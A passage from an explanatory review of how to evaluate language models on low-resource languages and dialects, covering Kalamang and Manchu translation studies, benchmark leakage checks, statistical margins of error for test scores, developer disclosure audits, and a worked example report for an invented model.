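In studies that add or remove material piece by piece, grammar helps least. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, tested GPT-4o on Manchu, a critically endangered language of north-east China. Adding a dictionary raised the score from 21.7 to 32.7 chrF, then adding similar example sentences raised it to 33.7, and adding grammar excerpts raised it to at most 33.8. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual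 Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained a model of 4 billion parameters to use such material and then tested it on Kalamang. In translation into Kalamang, leaving out the dictionary lowered the score by 8.4 chrF points, leaving out the example sentences by 7.3, and leaving out the grammar by 1.5. But each prompt contained only two grammar passages, which the program chose by matching strings of text, so they may not have been very relevant to the sentence being translated.

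Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, challenged the conclusion using pairs of invented languages. Each rule in their grammars pairs a construction or word in one language with its equivalent in the other. For example, one rule might put the verb before its object in the first language and after it in the second. The model received the rules and one sentence to translate, with no example translations, and only an exact match counted as correct.

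GPT-5 was almost perfect on the shortest sentences and smallest grammars, so it can translate from rules. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards the several thousand rules that Petty and colleagues think a human language needs, and also fell on sentences of more than 20 words. Differences in word order hardly affected accuracy, but verb endings and unfamiliar scripts lowered it. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word, inventing a word or leaving one untranslated.

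This result is compatible with the Kalamang scores, because GPT-5 is a much stronger model than Gemini 1.5 Flash and formal rules are easier to apply than a linguist's prose. The errors also suggest that much of the difficulty is in finding the right word, which fits the importance of vocabulary in the Kalamang results.

### Newer models and harder sentences

Newer models have made little progress in translating Kalamang without reference material. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tested Kalamang-to-English translation on 500 sentences from the grammar book. GPT-5.2 scored 12.0 chrF++, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 11.3. Gemini 1.5 Flash had scored 12.7 on the original test sentences, so there is no sign that models have since learned much Kalamang from the web.

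Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 27.8 with sections of the grammar in the prompt. The test sentences came from the same book as these sections, so an evaluator copying the design needs to make sure that no section contains a test sentence.

Meta's *Llama 4* page reports that the larger Maverick model scored 54.0 on translation into Kalamang with half the book and 50.8 with all of it, so more material did not help. Meta gives no score without the book, so the results don't check whether the model had already been exposed to Kalamang in training. Nobody seems to have published Kalamang results for the strongest models of late 2026.

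High scores on Kalamang also don't mean that a model can translate ordinary writing. In tests by Shaw and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored 56.7 chrF when translating into Kalamang with only sentence pairs to work from. They then tested Kanuri, a language of about 9.7 million people around Lake Chad, using a grammar they had digitised themselves. They wrote new English sentences around words from a Kanuri dictionary, and native speakers translated them. Given the dictionary and 2,001 sentence pairs from the grammar, GPT-4.1 scored only 19.2, compared with 13.6 with no material. A linguist using the grammar and dictionary scored 19.3.

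GPT-4.1 scored 32.6 on simple sentences from a Kanuri language course, so the longer, more complex sentences accounted for much of the difficulty. In blind comparisons on the dictionary-based set, native speakers found GPT-4.1's Kanuri more natural than another speaker's translation less than 10% of the time.

### Whether the test has leaked

The Kalamang test sentences were public before the benchmark existed. Aycock and colleagues note that the sentences have been online since November 2020, on a dictionary website and in its code repository. *SIEVE* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, prints no example items to prevent leakage, but the sentences were already public.

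Aycock and colleagues argue that leakage does not matter as long as models do so badly without the book. Experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues lend this some support, since leaked translations hardly raised scores in languages the models had not learned. The argument is not conclusive, however, because a model with a dictionary in the prompt might recognise a Kalamang sentence and recall its translation. The baseline without the book would not reveal this, because it provides no dictionary.

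Pei and colleagues used a cipher that can serve as a further check. They replaced every vowel in the Manchu text with the next vowel and every consonant with the next consonant, so *amban* became *encep*. They enciphered the dictionary entries and example sentences the same way and left the English unchanged. Every model did somewhat worse on the enciphered text, and DeepSeek-V3's performance dropped the most, perhaps because its large Chinese corpora contained more Manchu.

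The remaining score must come mostly from the prompt. The drop in score is harder to interpret, because a cipher also disguises names and loanwords and changes how words split into tokens. *Rashid* (2026) turns the idea into a general test framework that compares a model's score on an enciphered language with its ordinary score in the same language. Evaluators can therefore use languages with better test sets than Kalamang has.

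### Why this says little about dialects

Speakers of a dialect usually want to know whether a model can understand it without a grammar book in every prompt. The Kalamang test does not answer that question, because Kalamang has no large relative from which a model could transfer knowledge. Enciphering a dialect would not answer it either, because enciphered Bhojpuri no longer looks like Hindi, so the cipher removes transfer from Hindi along with the effect of earlier exposure to Bhojpuri.

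The baseline also stops working as a check for exposure when a language has well-known relatives. Ravikumar and colleagues included Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect from Switzerland. Without material, the three models scored 19.6 to 22.6 chrF++ when translating into English, roughly twice their Kalamang scores. Ravikumar and colleagues suggest that text in related Romansh varieties helped. Text in Tuatschin itself would have the same effect, so a high baseline doesn't show whether the models had seen Tuatschin.

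Šnajdr and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They tuned a model on several languages, including four standard varieties of Romansh, then tested it without any material in the prompt. Its chrF score rose from 24.1 to 42.4 when translating two other Romansh varieties into German, but fell from 14.7 to 13.6 when translating English into Kalamang. A test on Kalamang alone would not have shown the benefit of training on related varieties.

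The size of that benefit is uncertain because the tuning also gave the model practice in producing German. One of the two held-out varieties was Sursilvan, and the tuning data included its dialect Tuatschin, so the test on Sursilvan was not strictly zero-shot.

### Choosing between real and artificial languages

A real language like Kalamang is better for testing whether a model could work with a newly documented language from its dictionary and recorded sentences. Kalamang has its own grammar and ways of expressing meaning, whereas an artificial relative of Hindi keeps Hindi's word order and most of its grammar. Artificial relatives are better for estimating transfer to a dialect, because the evaluator can control how much they differ from a language the model knows.

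Using both makes sense when the model will have a dialect dictionary or example sentences in its prompt. The evaluator can test a real dialect and its artificial counterparts with and without equivalent material. The scores without the material estimate transfer, plus the effect of any earlier exposure to the real dialect. How much the scores improve when the material is added shows how much the model learned from the prompt. Testing a language like Kalamang shows how much the model can learn from such material when it has almost no related knowledge to build on.

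If a dictionary helps much less with the real dialect than with its artificial counterparts, the model may already have known the words. This is only weak evidence of exposure, because a model also gains little from material it can't use. Grammar sections raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 16.5 points on Kalamang but only 1.2 on Tuatschin, which suggests prior knowledge of Tuatschin. Yet they added only 0.8 points on Mandan, a Native American language that Ravikumar and colleagues believe is absent from the training data. The model may have been unable to use the Mandan sections because the language packs a great deal of grammar into each word.

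## Reporting the score with its uncertainty

Even a clean test gives only an estimate, because another set of equally good questions would produce a different score. Many dialect tests are so small that a gap between the dialect and the standard language may be only sampling error. Yet *evalci* (2026) points out that most evaluations come without an error bar.

### The margin around one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The true accuracy, *p*, is the share of that larger set the model would get right. Each question scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so the variance of its score is

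*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

Averaging *n* independent questions divides this variance by *n*. The standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a model that gets 60% on 204 questions, the standard error is 3.4 points and the margin is 6.7 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions.

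This rule is less reliable on very small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions for models with true accuracies anywhere between 0% and 100%. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The rule fails most clearly when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 20 questions of a dialect test correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which would run from 84% to 100% here. For 60 right answers out of 100, the two methods nearly agree, with the rule giving 50.4% to 69.6% and Wilson giving 50.2% to 69.1%.

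BLEU is not an average of right and wrong answers, so the evaluator needs another method to estimate its uncertainty. They can draw sentences from the test at random, with replacement, recalculate BLEU, and repeat this many times to see how much the score varies.

Randomly sampling a model's answers adds noise to its score. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, asking each question twice and averaging the results reduces the variance by a third. More repetitions can reduce it by at most two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

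The wording of the prompt can matter more than either. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024), which introduced AfriXNLI, tried five prompts on each of several models. Depending on the prompt, the average accuracy of mT0-XXL, a 13-billion-parameter multilingual model, on the African languages ranged from 33.4%, which is no better than guessing, to 51.0%. The sampling margin does not account for such differences. An evaluator should choose the prompt on separate questions or report the scores for several prompts, since picking the best one on the test itself inflates the result.

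### Pairing the dialect with the standard language

Suppose a model gets 68% in the standard language and 60% in a dialect, on the same 204 questions. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 8-point gap has a margin of error of 9.3 points. But the scores are not independent, because a question that is hard in one language is usually hard in the other.

A paired comparison looks at each question in both languages. The difference is +1 if the model is right only in the standard language, −1 if it is right only in the dialect, and 0 otherwise. If *b* and *c* are the shares of questions with +1 and −1, the average difference is *b* − *c*, and its standard error is

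SE = √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*)

If the model gets 12% of the questions right only in the standard language and 4% only in the dialect, the gap is still 8 points, but the margin is 5.4. The data now support a real loss of about 3 to 13 points. The table gives the margins, in points, for tests of different sizes with the same percentages.

| Questions | One score of 60% | Gap of 8 points, unpaired | Gap of 8 points, paired |
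|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 7.7 |
| 204 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| 500 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,012 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 2.4 |

The evaluator needs the individual answers for this, so anyone publishing dialect scores should publish those too, or at least *b* and *c*.

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of δ at the 5% level, the number of questions should be about

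*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / δ²

where *V* is the variance of the difference on one question. With the percentages above, detecting an 8-point gap takes about 190 questions. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 1,400 if the two languages still disagreed on 16% of questions. Few dialect tests are that large, so a finding of "no significant difference" often means only that the test was too small.

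### Comparing twenty dialects

If a model did equally well in the standard language and in twenty dialects, a 5% significance threshold would still flag one dialect on average. If the twenty results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. On a parallel test they are not independent, so the probability will differ, but the average is still one false alarm.

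The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For twenty dialects, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the margin grows from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors. The paired margin on 204 questions rises from 5.4 to 8.3 points, so the 8-point gap is no longer significant. The correction works even when the results depend on one another, but it misses more real differences than an uncorrected test. An evaluator particularly interested in one dialect should therefore name it before running the test and treat the other nineteen as exploratory. The *evalci* software includes corrections of this kind and paired comparisons.

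Chance also affects rankings. If a model had a true accuracy of 60% on each of twenty dialects, and each dialect had its own test of 204 questions, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 13 points. An unexpectedly high score for the top dialect is therefore weak evidence that the model was trained on it.

Averaging over dialects hides a different uncertainty, the variation between them. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) measured this kind of variation between languages for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on XQuAD, the multilingual reading test. The standard deviation between languages ranged from 5 to 12 F1 points across the four models. Within a language, the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers together contributed only about 0.7 to 1.5 points on average.

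When a claim is about dialects in general, the dialects tested are a sample. If scores vary between dialects with a standard deviation of 8 points, an average over five of them has a standard error of at least 3.6 points, however many questions each test contains. An average can also hide opposite results in different languages. Sälevä and colleagues found that a model called Clarus beat Gemma 2 by 8.8 points in English but lost to it by 9.0 in German.

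### Questions with the same source

The formulas so far assume that questions are independent. But sentences from the same FLORES-200 article share a subject, and a model that misunderstands it may get several of them wrong. If each source supplies *m* questions, and the scores of two questions from the same source have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

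With four sentences per article and a correlation of 0.1 between results on sentences from the same article, the variance of the score is 1.3 times what it would be if the sentences were independent. The 204 sentences then provide as much information as 157 independent ones, and the margin of error for a score of 60% grows from 6.7 to 7.7 points.

The effect can be much larger. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied mathematics problems generated from templates by changing names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time. The correlation was about 0.74 between problems from one template but only about 0.03 between programming tasks from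 the same code repository, so an evaluator can't assume a value for newspaper or encyclopedia text. Qiu estimated the correlation from earlier results. With a parallel test, an evaluator can similarly use scores in the standard language to get a first estimate of the correlation for the dialect.

Pooling languages also creates dependence between items. The 2,500 MGSM items in Miller's calculation are 250 questions, each in ten languages. Accounting for this dependence made the standard error of the overall score 1.88 times as large.

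A single translator is harder to deal with, because a translator who keeps close to the standard wording shifts the whole score. Similarly, in Qiu's most extreme case, with 40 programming tasks from a single repository, intervals calculated by resampling whole repositories never contained the true score, because there was only one repository to resample. Pairing does not help either, because the translator affects only the dialect versions of the questions. The evaluator could ask another speaker to translate 100 of the questions independently and report both scores.

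### A study of how many questions are enough

In *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy on AfriXNLI changes with the number of test questions. They drew random subsets of 50 to 500 questions in 16 languages and scored two models of about 0.6 billion parameters, XLM-R Large and AfroXLM-R Large, with no further training. XLM-R's average accuracy in Yoruba fell from 35.3% on 50 questions to 28.9% on 500, a pattern they call "small-sample optimism". The sample size beyond which XLM-R's average accuracy changed by no more than half a point ranged from 200 questions in Shona to more than 500 in Wolof. They recommend using at least 300 questions.

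Random subsets cannot overstate the score on average, because every question is equally likely to be selected, whatever the subset's size. The published averages appear to cover three subsets per size. An average over three subsets of 50 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the fall in Yoruba is less than two standard errors. That result is also for only one of 32 combinations of language and model.

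The scores stabilise at larger subset sizes partly because the subsets overlap. With 600 test questions per language, any two subsets of 500 share at least 400. At an accuracy of 33%, random subsets of 500 would vary around the full-test score with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. A new test of 500 questions would still have a 95% margin of error of ±4.1 points.

More seriously, most of the models did no better than guessing. XLM-R scored 33.1% on 500 Swahili questions. In the *IrokoBench* experiments, XLM-R-large scored 74.2% in Swahili after Adelani and colleagues trained it on English inference data. The public version that Tiwari and colleagues cite had been trained on XNLI's test items, and it scored 97.8% in Ogunade's study. A score of 33% therefore suggests an error in the set-up. For example, if the program had swapped the labels for "entailment" and "contradiction", a near-perfect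 model would get only the neutral third of the questions right.

AfroXLM-R's F1 scores were mostly around 0.2, and a model that always gave the same answer would get 0.17. The paper does not mention tuning AfroXLM-R for inference. The model's accuracy on a subset may simply reflect how many questions there have the label it predicts most often.

The study therefore provides no evidence for a threshold of 300 questions, or that the number of questions needed differs between languages. At 60% accuracy, 300 questions give a margin of error of 5.5 points, which is narrow enough for some comparisons but not others.

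### What developers disclose

The evaluator can calculate sampling error from the answers alone, but estimating exposure and leakage usually requires information from the developer. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for this information in 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, 15 with downloadable weights and 8 closed. For each model, they checked whether the developer had disclosed the languages in the training data, reported any multilingual test, listed the languages tested, named a method for detecting leakage, and published the results.

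Of the 23 releases, 35% reported no multilingual test and 87% reported no leakage analysis. The three that did report a leakage analysis were Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-OSS, all with downloadable weights. Nine of the 15 open-weight releases disclosed their training languages, but none of the closed ones did. On a scale of 0 to 5, the open-weight releases averaged 2.47 and the closed ones 0.75.

Even these scores may be too high. The method credited to Gemma, "quality reweighting", sounds like a way to select training text rather than to measure how many test items leaked.

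An earlier audit, *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), found usable information about overlap for nine of 30 models. Four had open training data, which outsiders could search, and the developers of the other five had published an analysis. The two audits cover different models and count different things, so comparing them does not show whether disclosure has improved. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should publish overlap figures with their scores, much as statisticians publish confidence intervals. For dialects, developers would have to publish separate figures for each language version of a test. Uppadhyay and colleagues propose a standard evaluation card with such details for every language.

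### A worked report

The following report is about an invented open model, a small dialect, and a public reading test with four answer options per question. The margins of error account for four questions per passage and a correlation of 0.1 between questions on the same passage.

| Part of the report | Result |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 3 to 13 million tokens of dialect text in the training data |
| Origin of the test | 500 questions on 125 passages; two speakers translated the standard version, itself a translation from English; public since 2024 |
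| Leakage check 1: search of the training data | No questions found in the dialect, the standard language or English; nine of the English passages found |
| Leakage check 2: 200 unpublished questions by dialect speakers | 59%, against 60% on the public test; difference 1 point, margin 9 |
| Accuracy | 68% in the standard language, 60% in the dialect; gap 8 points, margin 3.9 |
| Performance drop | 19%, with a 95% range of 10% to 27% |
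| Ten artificial dialects at a similar distance from the standard | 52% on average, ranging from 47% to 57% |

The exposure range is based on 40,000 documents that a language classifier labelled as the dialect. Speakers checked a random sample of 400 and found that 60 (15%) were genuine, with a 95% range of 12% to 19%. On other texts known to be in the dialect, the classifier's recall ranged from 30% for chat messages to 75% for edited prose. Combining the extremes of these two ranges gives about 6,000 to 25,000 genuine documents, or 3 to 13 million tokens at 500 tokens per document.

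The search included a dialect sentence known to be in the corpus, to confirm that the search worked. The nine English passages are probably the original articles, and they do not contain the answers to the questions. Leakage would tend to raise the public score above the score on the unpublished questions, and so would translations that stayed too close to the standard, so comparing the two scores helps check for both. But the margin of error is wide enough that, if the two sets are equally difficult, the public score could still be inflated by up to about 10 points.

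The artificial dialects measure how well the model handles unfamiliar forms of the standard language. The model scored 27 points above chance on them, compared with 35 on the real dialect. If the artificial dialects are a fair match for the real one, transfer from the standard language could account for about three quarters of the model's above-chance score on the real dialect. The other 8 points could come from dialect text in the training data, from words that resemble synonyms the model knows, or from a test that is too easy.

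The strongest claim these results support is that the model kept 73% to 90% of its above-chance performance on this reading test in the dialect, after training on roughly 3 to 13 million tokens of it. This assumes there was no leakage too small for the checks to find. Transfer from the standard language could explain most of this retained performance.

The results don't support the usual sentence, "the model generalises zero-shot to this dialect". "Zero-shot" is inconsistent with the estimate of how much dialect text the model saw in training. "Generalises" attributes the score to transfer, but measuring transfer's share would require a comparison with a model trained without the dialect text. "To this dialect" extends a result on translated reading questions to conversation, writing and every other use. The sentence also omits how much performance the model lost.

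With a closed model, the evaluator would have to replace the token range with "unknown" and leave out the corpus search. The evaluator could still use the scores, the unpublished questions and the artificial dialects to describe how well the model reads the dialect, but could not say how much dialect text it was trained on.
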